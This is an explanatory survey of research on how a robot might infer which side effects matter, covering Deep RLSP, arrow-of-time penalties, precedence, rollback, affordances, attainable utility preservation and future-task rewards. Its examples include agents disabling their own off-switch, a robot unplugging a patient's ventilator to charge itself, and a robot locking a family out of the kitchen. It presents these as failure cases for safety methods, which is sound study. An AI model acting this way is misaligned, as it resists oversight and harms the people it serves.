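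The features then depend on what those other states contain. Most came from agents acting at random, which was a problem for the pole-balancing task because a pole falls over almost at once under random actions. The inverse dynamics model never learned what a balanced pole looks like, so the researchers added runs from an expert that could already balance it. These runs were unlabelled, but adding them required someone to know which behaviour was missing.

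### What the simulated robots learned

Lindner and colleagues tested Deep RLSP in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The tasks were to balance a pole on a cart (the inverted pendulum), to make a flat two-legged runner (the half-cheetah) run forward or backward, and to make a one-legged hopper move forward. For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward and gave Deep RLSP only 1, 10 or 50 states from the expert's runs. They then trained a new agent on the reward Deep RLSP inferred and scored the agent by the true reward.

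They compared it with three other methods. Two of them, AverageFeatures and Waypoints, ignore the past. AverageFeatures averages the encodings of the observed states and rewards the agent for staying similar to that average. Waypoints rewards the agent for being close to any one of the observed states. The table omits Waypoints because it is identical to AverageFeatures with one state and nearly always scored lower with 10 or 50. The third method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains an agent until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, and it was given the expert's actions as well as the states. The scores are averages over three runs, listed in order for 1, 10 and 50 states.

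| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 303 / 335 / 339 | 6 / 3 / 6 | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Cheetah, forward | 13,236 | 4,591 / 6,917 / 6,078 | 6,466 / 6,245 / 4,504 | −288 / −296 / −54 |
| Cheetah, backward | 13,361 | 5,730 / 7,917 / 7,588 | 12,443 / 12,829 / 11,616 | −335 / −283 / 2,113 |
| Hopper, a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 68 / 47 / 72 | 99 / 159 / 65 | 991 / 813 / 501 |
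| Hopper, a fall costs points | 3,363 | 1,850 / 2,998 / 1,667 | 2,537 / 3,103 / 2,078 | 990 / 784 / 508 |

Getting a cheetah to run by learning from a single state is impressive, but on the backward run AverageFeatures reached 93% of the expert's score from one state, while Deep RLSP reached 43%. AverageFeatures does not simulate the past, so doing so made the result worse on this task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a single state specifies running very well. Each state includes the speeds of the joints as well as their positions, so a reward for resembling a body that is moving backward quickly is close to a reward for running backward.

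AverageFeatures failed on the pendulum, scoring 6 out of 1,000. This is harder to explain, since an upright pole also seems easy to recognize from one state. Deep RLSP averaged 303, but with a standard error of 299 over three runs and no negative scores, which means one run balanced the pole most of the time and the other two dropped it almost immediately. The hopper's low scores in the first version are partly an artefact of the scoring. Deep RLSP's hopper did hop, but it fell over and ended the run, while GAIL's scored more by standing still or falling slowly.

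Inferring history mattered more for unusual skills. From one state of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance and move slowly forward, though it sometimes fell on its back. For jumping, it learned erratic hops from one state and came close to the original jumps only with 50. The behavior AverageFeatures learned resembled neither skill. The researchers judged this mainly by watching videos, because the numerical measure they tried was inconclusive.

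They also report that when they trained a new agent for much longer on the rewards inferred for these two skills, it did worse. The balancing cheetah, for example, tended to fall over or do forward flips. This matters for side effects because the inferred rewards led to good behaviour only when optimized weakly, and a household robot would presumably optimize its reward as hard as it could.

### The vases were in a different experiment

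The MuJoCo tasks measure whether an agent can copy a skill. They contain nothing the agent could break, so it could copy the skill perfectly without having learned what to leave alone.

Lindner and colleagues ran Deep RLSP in the gridworlds from the original RLSP experiments, and it behaved correctly wherever RLSP had. However, they switched off the encoder and used the original hand-written features, because self-supervised learning had no basis for distinguishing the purple door, for example, from any other location in that world. Deep RLSP therefore spared the vase using hand-written features, but was not tested on whether it could do so with learned ones, as it would have to in a real house.

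AverageFeatures did badly in the gridworlds. It ignored the vase because the feature counted broken vases, and there were none, so the feature's value was zero. It would probably have succeeded if the feature had counted unbroken vases. In the battery world, it inferred that nobody should use up the batteries, because it could not infer that someone had already used one to keep the train running. Simulating the past was clearly useful here.

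The gridworld check also relied on some human knowledge. The researchers had written the specified rewards to produce bad behaviour, so they could raise the weight on the inferred reward from zero until the robot's behaviour changed. In an ordinary house, nobody would know in advance that the robot's first plan was wrong.

All of this work dates from 2021, and its weak points were mostly the learned models. Lindner and colleagues found it hard to train good inverse models and expected progress in self-supervised learning to help directly. That seems likely, but better models would not make a single state more informative about which features matter.

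### How people do it

People often infer what someone did in a room from what they left behind, and psychologists have measured how well they do it. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022) showed 40 American adults 23 pictures of a small room seen from above. Each picture had up to three doors, three corners that someone might have been heading to, and one pile of cookie crumbs. Participants judged which door the person had used and which corner they were going to.

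The researchers compared the answers with a model that works a lot like RLSP:

p(door, goal | scene) ∝ p(door, goal) · Σ p(scene | path) · p(path | door, goal)

The model sums over possible paths, assuming that people mostly take efficient ones and that crumbs are equally likely to fall at any point along them. Its predictions correlated with the participants' answers at 0.94, including on pictures where the right answer was to be unsure. A statistical rule based on distances between crumbs, doors and corners correlated at only 0.49, even though the researchers had fitted it to people's answers.

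In a second experiment, another 40 adults drew the path they thought the person had taken. The doors and corners on those paths matched the first group's judgements closely (a correlation of 0.89), which suggests that people reconstruct events rather than apply a shortcut. A third group of 40 saw two piles of crumbs and judged whether one or two people had been in the room. The model fitted these judgements less well (0.76, with a wide margin of error). RLSP can't be used for this question, since it assumes one person.

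Chandra and colleagues kept the same basic model but borrowed backward sampling from computer graphics, where software traces light from the camera back to the lamps because most rays that leave a lamp never reach the camera. This faster method let them try harder scenes. In one, a fire alarm interrupts someone spelling a word with six letter blocks, and the observer sees only the blocks left on the table. The algorithm's estimates of which blocks the person had touched correlated strongly with human judgements. This is close to what a careful robot needs to know, because only the blocks that somebody placed are evidence of effort.

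Infants show some of this ability. Yale Scientific's *Through the Eyes of Children* describes experiments in which George Newman and colleagues (2010) tested infants of about 12 months. A curtain hid a set of blocks while a ball either tidied or scattered them. The infants looked longer, a sign of surprise, when a plain ball appeared to have tidied the blocks than when it appeared to have scattered them. When the ball had eyes, they looked about equally long at both outcomes. The researchers found the same contrast between a human hand and a robotic one, and children aged four to six made similar judgements about a sister and a gust of wind.

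The infants' expectation runs in one direction only: order suggests an agent, while disorder could come from anyone or anything. A robot with the same expectation would protect a neat stack of papers and might take a carefully spread-out one for the work of a draught. Adults can override it. In a review of this research, Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) report that people's tendency to infer an agent from order disappears, or even reverses, when a natural force such as gravity could have produced the order. Children also learn which actions leave traces at all. Lifting an upturned cup full of rice leaves grains behind, but lifting one with a few large stones in it may leave nothing, in an example that Lopez-Brau and colleagues take from Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger, in *What happened here?*

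Jara-Ettinger and Schachner also discuss objects that people place as messages, such as an item left on a seat to show that someone is coming back. A robot that moved a scarf from a chair to a coat hook would damage nothing and could easily put it back, but the scarf's owner might lose the seat. To foresee this, the robot would have to infer why the scarf was there.

These experiments show that a single scene can reveal a surprising amount, but Lopez-Brau and colleagues helped the participants by telling them that the person had gone straight to one of three corners. Uchiyama (2026), in *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment*, argues that observers can infer goals this way only among goals they already know. Someone who has never heard of a postal service can't work out why a stranger is pushing paper into a metal box. The crumb experiments also tested inferences about where people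 were going, not how much anyone would mind if a vase broke on the way, which a system would need to know to decide how heavily to penalize breaking it.

### Recent work on household scenes

Unlike Deep RLSP, most of the newer household research gives a description of the scene to a large language model and uses the model's prior knowledge of kitchens to decide where things should go. In *OMAR* (2026), for example, a vision-language model labels the objects on a shelf and notes attributes such as contents and packaging. The system builds a three-dimensional map of the objects, and a language model infers how the owner has organized the shelf. The system then ranks places for an object it has never seen, without the owner stating any preference. Its placements fitted the existing arrangement better than those of simpler systems. The experiments tested where to put a new object, so they provide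 little evidence about which existing objects the robot must not disturb.

Other 2026 work still relies on observing actions. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) infers goals from short animations of two shapes pushing objects around. Its model, which combines planning with a physics simulation, came closer to the judgements of 200 participants than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that has since been superseded. It did worst when the shapes were trying to move the same object to different places. In those cases it identified 59% of the goals, while people identified 76%. The model had the whole interaction to work from, whereas a robot that arrives afterwards would see only where the object ended up.

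The most detailed household test is PARSEC, a benchmark from *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025). To build it, the researchers had 72 online workers each arrange six sets of objects in a virtual pantry, fridge, bathroom cabinet, dresser or display shelf. They then removed some objects from one arrangement and tested whether a model could put them back where that worker had put them.

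| Model | What it saw of the worker's arrangements | Correct placements |
|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | Five earlier arrangements and the current scene | 59% |
| APRICOT, without questions to the user | Five earlier arrangements and the current scene | 53% |
| TidyBot-Random | One earlier arrangement | 44% |
| ConSOR | The current scene only | 37% |

ConSOR's task is the closest to RLSP's, since it is given one scene and no history. Its score fell to 31% on kinds of furniture missing from its training data. Seeing more scenes explains only part of the gap between ConSOR and ContextSortLM, because ConSOR is a specialized network while the other three methods use a 2023 version of GPT-4. Current language models would probably score higher. When the scene already held many objects, ConSOR did about as well as TidyBot-Random, so a well-filled shelf can be as informative as a separate example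 of its owner's habits.

The workers were also paid to arrange pictures of objects, and nobody lived with the shelves afterward. The scenes therefore show where the workers chose to put things, but they don't reflect months of care like those that made the vase informative.

Ramachandruni and Chernova then asked 108 people to rank the models' arrangements. The raters accepted most variations but objected when a model put something irrelevant on an easy-to-reach shelf or in a place with a special purpose, such as a fridge's vegetable drawer. The accuracy score counts every misplaced object equally, so it doesn't reflect this distinction, and neither did the equal weights in the room with the vase.

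## Can the order of events show which changes are costly?

RLSP and Deep RLSP both need a room that someone has been looking after. The order of events seems to provide evidence without such a person. In almost any set of recordings, vases break and broken vases stay broken, so a system that learns to sort shuffled frames into the right order has to learn which changes go only one way. Nobody has to label the frames, because the camera recorded when it took them. This approach needs only recordings, whereas relative reachability, which penalizes changes that are hard to undo, needs a model of the dynamics and a baseline.

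### A number that rises with time

Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, train a function h that gives every state a number, which they call the h-potential. Training pushes h to rise from one moment to the next, and a penalty on large changes stops it from growing without limit:

maximize E[h(s′) − h(s)] − λ · E[(h(s′) − h(s))²]

s and s′ are consecutive states in a recording, E is the average over these pairs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a change happens equally often in both directions, the increases and decreases in h cancel in the first term and only the penalty remains, so the best h stays constant across that change. But if the change only happens in one direction, h can increase with it.

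For example, suppose a world has two states, 1 and 2, and is equally likely to start in either. After one step, it is in state 2 with probability a and in state 1 with probability 1 − a, wherever it started. Let g be the gap h(2) − h(1).

- With probability a/2 the world moves from 1 to 2, and h changes by g.
- With probability (1 − a)/2 it moves from 2 to 1, and h changes by −g.
- Otherwise it stays put, and h doesn't change.

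The average change is (2a − 1)g/2 and the average squared change is g²/2, so training maximizes (2a − 1)g/2 − λg²/2. The maximum is at g = (2a − 1)/(2λ), which equals 2a − 1 when λ = 0.5. The gap is then 0 when a = 0.5, because neither direction is favoured, and 0.8 when a = 0.9. Its maximum is 1, when the world always ends up in state 2.

The gap also depends on the length of the recording. After the first step, this world moves from 1 to 2 as often as from 2 to 1, so further steps add to the penalty but not to the rise. Over ten steps, the gap for a = 0.9 shrinks from 0.8 to about 0.19, and only a change that never reverses keeps its full gap of 1.

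To turn h into a cost, Rahaman and colleagues subtract its increases from the task reward r:

r̂ = r − β · max(h(s′) − h(s), 0)

The coefficient β sets how much the increases matter. A fall in h earns nothing.

In *ICLR Rebuttals*, the researchers tell peer reviewers that their method resembles inverse reinforcement learning, but replaces the expert with a "dumb" agent and looks for the reward that a random policy maximizes. RLSP, by contrast, looks for a reward that would explain what Alice did. The random policy's reward reflects where the world tends to go when nobody is steering it, and the penalty discourages the robot from pushing the world in that direction.

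### Vases, boxes and a car in a valley

The vase experiment used a 7 × 7 grid with a vase in about half of the squares. When the agent entered a square with a vase, the vase broke and disappeared. Rahaman and colleagues trained the potential, h, on 4,096 recordings of an agent moving at random for 128 steps. The potential stayed level while the agent moved around and jumped by about the same amount each time a vase broke, so h had in effect learned to count broken vases. That is a good result for a method without labels, although the researchers made the task easier by giving vases a separate layer in the input.

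They then added distractions. When they attached an image of random pixels to each state, the signal became noisier but the jumps remained clearly visible. When they attached a clock, an image that brightened steadily over the recording, h rose with it at every step, but the jumps were still mostly visible on top of this rise.

The clock is the more worrying result, because many things in a house also change steadily whatever the robot does. Candles burn down, carpets wear and dust settles. If these changes raise h slightly at each step, the robot receives a small penalty each time, and a longer route around a vase adds up to a larger one. A cut-off that ignores small increases would help, but someone has to choose it.

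When Rahaman and colleagues used h to train a cautious agent, the order of events identified the breakages, but the researchers chose how heavily to penalize them. They ignored any rise in h below 5,000 (the units are arbitrary), counted every larger rise as 1, and set the penalty weight β to 4. Breaking a vase therefore subtracted 4 from the reward, while a step toward the goal added 1. The cautious agent broke fewer vases than an ordinary agent but also reached the goal less often. Some of that drop was probably unavoidable, since with so many vases some layouts may have had no clear path.

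In Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, h rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall and stayed level while the agent walked around. In one recording, h fell again when the agent got the box away from the wall, so the sharp rise meant that the push was hard to undo, not necessarily impossible.

In the mountain-car world, random forces push a car around a valley. With friction, h was highest where the car stood still at the bottom, and its graph, flipped upside down, closely matched the shape of the hills. Without friction, the car kept swinging back and forth, and h became nearly flat and uninformative. Learning an arrow of time thus requires a world in which some change tends to go in one direction, but that change can be harmless, like a car rolling to a stop.

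In a less well-known test that is closer to household care, each square of a grid held a tomato plant that lost 2% of its moisture per step and died if it dried out completely. The potential rose as the plants dried. When the agent watered a plant, the potential fell by an amount that closely tracked the moisture gained. Rahaman and colleagues could use this drop as a reward for watering without telling the agent that anyone wanted tomatoes, but the same recordings would also produce a reward for watering weeds.

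### Counting which event comes first

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues took a more direct route in *There Is No Turning Back* (2021). Their measure, precedence, is the probability that event A comes before event B in a recording that contains both:

precedence(A, B) = n(A before B) / (n(A before B) + n(B before A))

Each n counts pairs of moments, one showing A and the other showing B. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) gives the example of a glass that falls from a table and shatters, which scores 1 because the glass on the table always comes first. A rubber ball that drops and bounces back scores 0.5. In larger worlds, a neural network estimates the score by learning to order shuffled pairs of events that occur within a fixed window of time.

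The table works out the score for some household changes, using an invented recording of five frames for each.

| Change from A to B | Frames in order | Pairs with A first | Pairs with B first | Precedence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase breaks | whole, whole, whole, broken, broken | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Egg cooks | raw, cooked, cooked, cooked, cooked | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Chair moves | in place, moved, moved, moved, in place | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
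| Ventilator stops | on, on, off, on, on | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Vase breaks, scored from a restorer's recording | broken, broken, whole, whole, whole | 0 | 6 | 0 |

An agent can use the score to apply a fixed penalty to any action that scores above a threshold, or to reject such actions and choose again. Ferret describes a test of the penalty in an open field, where walking on the grass turned it brown. The task reward didn't depend on the grass. An ordinary agent took the shortest route and damaged some of the grass, while the agent with the penalty kept to the path.

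With a suitable threshold, an agent that passed randomly chosen actions through the filter balanced a pole on a cart for all 50,000 steps, whereas standard learning agents typically lasted fewer than 3,000. This task suits the method unusually well, because the pole falling is both hard to undo and what the designer wants to prevent.

Sokoban shows how penalizing irreversible actions differs from filtering them out. Ferret estimates that only about 1% of actions in the game are irreversible, but that roughly half of the levels can't be solved without at least one, for instance because a box belongs next to a wall. A filter that blocked every irreversible action would make those levels impossible. The agent with the penalty solved virtually all the levels, so it must have made irreversible pushes when the reward for finishing justified them.

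The length of the window also matters. In one of Ferret's examples, a box against a wall can be freed, but doing so takes 17 actions. A system that compared only moments a few steps apart would record the box moving to the wall but never returning.

Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, point out another limitation. Once an object has fallen out of a robot's reach and come to rest, every frame is identical, so a film of it looks the same forward and backward. A detector based on time order therefore can't distinguish an object that is lost for good from one resting harmlessly on a table. Shaik and Venkataraman test recoverability directly by saving the state of a simulator and searching for a way back, which nobody can do in a real kitchen. The problem is less serious for a side-effect penalty, since the robot can be penalized when the object falls.

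### Undoing mistakes

*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) combines an estimate of reversibility with an undo operation. For each state and action, the agent keeps a running estimate Φ (phi) of how often it returns to that state within K steps, and it is penalized in proportion to 1 − Φ. Separately, if an action turns out much worse than expected, a rollback returns the agent to the previous state.

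They tested the method in two small standard worlds, over 100,000 episodes each. In CliffWalking, the agent crosses a 4 × 12 grid beside a cliff. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and a fall carries a penalty of 100 and sends the agent back to the start. In Taxi, the agent collects and delivers a passenger on a 5 × 5 grid, and an illegal pick-up or drop-off carries a penalty of 10. The full method reduced falls by 99.8% and illegal actions by 99.9%. They also ran the parts of the method separately to identify the source of the improvement.

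| Agent | Falls per episode | Reward, CliffWalking | Illegal actions per episode | Reward, Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 2.209 | −399.8 | 110.2 | −1,652.9 |
| Reversibility penalty only | 2.378 | −427.5 | 111.8 | −1,686.1 |
| Rollback only | 0.004 | −174.9 | 0.03 | −551.8 |
| Full method | 0.004 | −179.8 | 0.07 | −567.1 |

All of the gain came from rollback. The reversibility penalty alone made both agents slightly worse than ordinary Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. Sorstkins and colleagues explain that in Taxi the penalty discouraged harmless, necessary loops as if they were hazards.

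Even the gain from rollback is smaller than it looks. In Taxi, the full method used 111.5 rollbacks per episode, about the same as the number of illegal actions the ordinary agent took, so the agent apparently kept making the same mistakes and having them erased. In CliffWalking, it took 182.9 steps per episode and rolled back 3.4 of them. Its reward of −179.8 is almost exactly −1 for each remaining step, which suggests that the erased falls were not penalized.

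The failures in these worlds are not irreversible. An agent that falls off the cliff can walk back to where it was, and an illegal drop-off leaves the taxi and passenger where they are. These failures are bad because the designers gave them rewards of −100 and −10. The rollback responds to those rewards, so the experiment can't show that reversibility reveals which changes are costly.

Rollback also needs some way to restore the previous state. A robot that could restore broken vases would not need to avoid breaking them. Shaik and Venkataraman tested rollback and other methods on a simulated robot that had to pass a trap that pulled harder than the robot could push. As the trap grew, every method that learned without outside resets got stuck more often, including the ones designed for safety. When the researchers weakened the pull and changed nothing else, none of these methods got stuck.

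### From one-way to bad

Using the order of events to decide which changes to penalize requires inferring that a change that always happens in one direction is hard to undo, and then that such a change is bad because it is hard to undo.

Events that happen in only one direction are usually hard to undo, but not always. *DisMo* (2025) describes a model that learns to represent motion in video. Its representations separated forward clips from reversed ones for actions such as diving into a pool, but not for push-ups. A dive looks absurd in reverse, yet its outcome is easy to undo, because the diver can climb out and neither the diver nor the pool has changed.

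The second inference is much weaker, as the vase and the egg show. Breaking the vase and cooking the egg both have a precedence of 1. The h-potential doesn't separate them either. With λ = 0.5, any change that never reverses has a gap of 1, however often it occurs, so the robot would get the same penalty for both. More data wouldn't help, because neither change can be undone and the scores already reflect that correctly. The difference is that someone wanted the egg cooked, which can't be inferred from the order of the frames.

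The task reward can outweigh the penalty, as Krakovna and colleagues argued in the case of omelettes and as the Sokoban agent showed. But if the robot must either break a vase or wear down a patch of carpet, and its task reward depends on neither, a penalty based on time order gives both the same weight, as relative reachability did.

### The restorer's workshop

The weights can also have the wrong sign, which is worse than being equal. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. In recordings of someone who practises it, broken pots come before whole ones, so h is higher for whole pots.

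Suppose that in the two-state world, state 1 is a whole pot and state 2 is a broken one. In a workshop where pots usually end up whole, a might be 0.1, which makes the gap −0.8. A robot that had learned from this workshop would receive no penalty for breaking a pot and a penalty of 0.8 for mending one. The last row of the precedence table shows the same reversal.

Rahaman and colleagues would ideally average over every possible way of acting, since very few ways of acting repair a broken vase. Because that isn't feasible, they use an agent that acts at random, reasoning that it won't repair a vase by accident. This works in a simulator, but in a real house, a robot moving at random would have to break vases to learn that they break. It would also explore badly. If it never reached the stove, it would never record a fire, and h could be the same for a burnt kitchen as for an intact one.

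Recordings of people are safer to collect, but people don't act at random. They cook eggs far more often than they break vases, and they wash, mend and tidy. *ICLR Rebuttals* calls learning from non-random data "perhaps the most important issue we do not address". The researchers suggest reweighting the data to resemble that of a random agent, but this can't supply events that people never let happen.

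*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same signal with the opposite sign. It uses videos of experts performing a task to train a network to predict how far apart in time two frames are and which came first. It then rewards a robot for moving from an earlier-looking frame to a later-looking one. With 100 videos per task and a separate signal for success, this method achieved almost perfect performance on nine of ten simulated manipulation tasks. It also outperformed the step-by-step reward that the tasks' designers had written by hand.

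In *Time Reversal as Self-Supervision* (Nair, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2018), a robot starts from a finished scene and disturbs it at random, which is much easier than building it. A recording of this, played backwards, shows how to reach the finished scene.

Later states are better in the expert videos and worse in the random disturbances, and nothing in the frames indicates which case applies. Liu and colleagues knew that their videos came from experts, and Nair and colleagues knew that their scene started out as someone wanted it. Rahaman and colleagues rely on a similar judgement when they treat what a random agent does to a room as damage. This judgement is reasonable for most rooms, but it comes from people rather than from the order of events.

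### Harm that leaves no trace

Some harms are brief. Suppose a robot unplugs a patient's ventilator for 20 seconds to charge its own battery, then plugs it back in. The patient is frightened and short of breath, but recovers. The ventilator goes from on to off and back to on, so its precedence is 0.5, the same as for the chair. The h-potential has the same problem, because recordings that contain as many restarts as stops give a gap of zero. Neither measure would penalize the robot for moving a chair or for cutting off someone's air.

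Including the patient in the description of the state only partly solves the problem. If the patient died, that would register as a one-way change, but with a precedence of 1 it would score no worse than the egg. If the patient recovered, the description would have to include something that lasted, such as the memory of the fright. But the memory of a pleasant conversation with a nurse is just as permanent. If the description is detailed enough to include memories, nearly everything a robot does leaves some permanent trace, and the clock problem returns on a larger scale. If it has too little detail, a change to the ventilator is treated like a change to a chair.

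## Do lost possibilities for action measure the cost of a change?

Breaking a kettle and boiling an egg are both irreversible, but people can't make tea with a broken kettle, whereas they can still eat a boiled egg. Counting what people can still do after a change might therefore help distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, which can't be done using the order of events. A robot could learn what people can do by handling objects or watching others use them, without anyone rating the results.

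### What an object lets someone do

The psychologist James Gibson coined the term "affordance" for an action that an environment makes possible for a particular agent. *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of water, which affords swimming to a fish but not to a land animal. Gibson also proposed describing objects by their uses. A seat, for instance, is anything raised off the ground that someone can sit on, whatever its shape or colour.

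Khetarpal and colleagues turn this into a definition by starting from an intent, the outcome that an action is supposed to have. A state s affords an action a if the actual outcome is close enough to the intended one:

d(Iₐ(s), P(· | s, a)) ≤ ε

Iₐ(s) gives the intended probabilities of the next states, and P(· | s, a) gives the actual ones. The distance d is half the sum of the absolute differences between them, so it is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose the intent of pressing a kettle's switch is to boil water. The distance is 0.05 for a kettle that works 95% of the time, 0.5 for one that works half the time, and 1 for a broken one. If ε is 0.1, only the first kettle affords boiling water.

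To learn affordances, Khetarpal and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether an action would fulfil an intent. Their agent moved at random around a square room with a wall across it, and the four intents were to move left, right, up and down. After each move, a simple rule checked whether the agent's position had changed in the intended direction, and the network learned from the results. The network correctly predicted that the agent couldn't move right when there was a wall to its right. The results aren't human labels, because they record how the agent moved rather than what anyone preferred.

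Video of people using objects could provide similar data, since the later frames show whether the water boiled. Unlike a robot's own trials, it would show what human bodies can do rather than what the robot can do. But people in videos mostly do what they have reason to do. A fire extinguisher goes unused in nearly every kitchen recording, so a system trained on these recordings might conclude that nothing can be done with it.

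The network was meant to speed up planning, not to prevent side effects, and the researchers wrote the intents themselves. They also point out that making coffee is an affordance of a coffee machine even for someone about to go to bed. To derive cost weights from affordances, a system also needs to know which possibilities matter.

### The only kettle

The simplest assumption is that they all matter equally. Suppose that a system has learned ten tasks that the members of a household can do. The cost of a change is then the total importance of the tasks it blocks:

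cost = Σₖ vₖ · max(pₖ(before) − pₖ(after), 0)

Here vₖ is the importance of task k, set at 1/10 for each, and pₖ is the probability that the household can do it.

- The household has no hob, so breaking its only kettle blocks three tasks: making tea, making instant noodles and filling a hot-water bottle. The cost is 0.3.
- Moving a chair blocks nothing, so it costs 0.
- Fitting a child lock to the medicine cabinet costs 0.1. The system had noticed that the child could open the cabinet and included that on its list.

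The weights for the kettle and the chair are sensible, and they came from facts about what the objects are for. They improve on relative reachability, which penalized a worn carpet as much as a broken vase, even though people can still walk on the carpet but can't put flowers in the vase. The weight for the child lock is wrong because the parents fitted the lock to block that task.

The weights also depend on how the system divides up the tasks. If it counts black, green and herbal tea separately, there are twelve tasks and losing the kettle blocks five of them, so the kettle's weight rises from 0.3 to 0.42. Weighting tasks by how often people do them would avoid this, but a fire extinguisher would then have almost no weight. Objects that people only want to keep are even harder to weight. Losing the only photograph of a grandparent may not block any task. The system could count looking at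 things as a task, but then almost any change in a room would block one.

### Preserving the robot's own abilities

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, approach the problem from the designer's side. A designer who gets the reward wrong can correct it later, but only if the agent hasn't already destroyed something that the corrected task needs. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), therefore penalizes actions that change how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals:

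R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the task reward, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility of goal i, meaning the total reward the agent could collect for that goal if it took action a now and then pursued the goal as well as possible. The denominator adjusts for the size of the rewards.

Suppose the other goals are the ten household tasks, each worth 1 if the robot can do it and 0 if it can't. Breaking the kettle changes three of the ten values, so the penalty is 0.3λ, or about 0.2 with the λ of 0.67 that Turner and colleagues used.

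Their experiments used random goals instead of household tasks. Each goal assigned every state a random reward between 0 and 1, which carries no information about what anyone wants. The experiments used 30 goals by default, but five were enough to prevent side effects in their gridworlds. They explain that this works because the values of different goals are correlated. For instance, wedging a crate in a corner changes the prospects for many goals at once. The table shows which agents caused each side effect.

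| Agent | Wedged a crate in a corner | Bumped into a person | Disabled its off-switch | Put a rescued vase back in danger | Blocked a pallet on its way to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Relative reachability | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AUP, penalizing losses only | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| AUP | No | No | No | No | No |

AUP penalizes gains as well as losses because of the off-switch test. An agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so.

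The drawback is that the robot is also penalized for useful gains. If the kettle is already broken, the robot can do seven of the ten tasks, and mending the kettle adds three. The penalty for mending it is therefore 3/7 of λ, more than the 3/10 for breaking it. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) uses a simplified formula that divides by the number of goals instead, which makes the two penalties equal. With either formula, a robot told to mend the kettle would still do so if the task reward were large enough, but one that merely noticed it was broken would have a reason to leave it alone. The same paper also tests AUP in a much larger game, with a single goal from a learned encoder.

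### Preparing for the next task

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward the agent for leaving the world in a state where it could do something else next. The extra reward is

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s), where Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so quicker tasks are worth more. With γ = 0.99, a task that takes 20 steps is worth 0.82, and an impossible one is worth 0. β weights future tasks relative to the present one, and D(s) is 1 when the present task ends and 1 − γ until then.

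Like the starting-state baseline, this reward gives the agent a reason to take sushi away from a customer, since no future task can involve a dish that someone has eaten. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's state s with the inaction baseline, s′:

Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))]

If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, Nᵢ(s′) is infinite and the task is worth nothing whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by taking the dish.

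They compared both versions with an ordinary agent and with one rewarded for being able to return to its starting state. In the coin worlds, boxes stand between the agent and two or three coins, and the side effect is pushing a box somewhere the agent can't retrieve it. The figures are averages per episode.

| Extra reward | Interference with sushi | Broken vase | Wedged box | Two coins: stuck boxes | Three coins: stuck boxes |
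|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks, with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

In the coin worlds, collecting the first coin is irreversible, so the reversibility reward produces the "what the hell effect", in which the agent stops being careful with the boxes. The future-task reward still distinguishes between a box the agent can use later and one it can't. The exact calculation ran out of memory with three coins, and with the neural network that replaced it, the agent still left about one box stuck per episode.

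AUP uses the stepwise-inaction baseline instead. Krakovna and colleagues defend their own choice, the inaction baseline, with the example of a robot that opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot for the expected breakage when it opens the door. Once outside, the robot has no reason to close the door, because doing nothing would now break the vase anyway. But the inaction baseline can lead an agent to put a rescued vase back in danger, which the stepwise baseline avoids.

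The penalty weights now depend on F, the list of future tasks and their probabilities. In the experiments, every possible state was equally likely to be the next goal. With this F, the future-task reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability in a world without randomness, and a worn carpet again carries the same penalty as a broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning F from human feedback, but that would reintroduce human labels.

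### Whose abilities count

AUP and the future-task reward both measure what the robot can do, which is reasonable if people can always ask the robot to use its abilities for them. But if the robot locks the kitchen with a code that only it has, it can still do all ten household tasks, so neither method penalizes it for shutting the family out. The methods also wouldn't penalize it much for unplugging the patient's ventilator, because that hardly changes the robot's own abilities.

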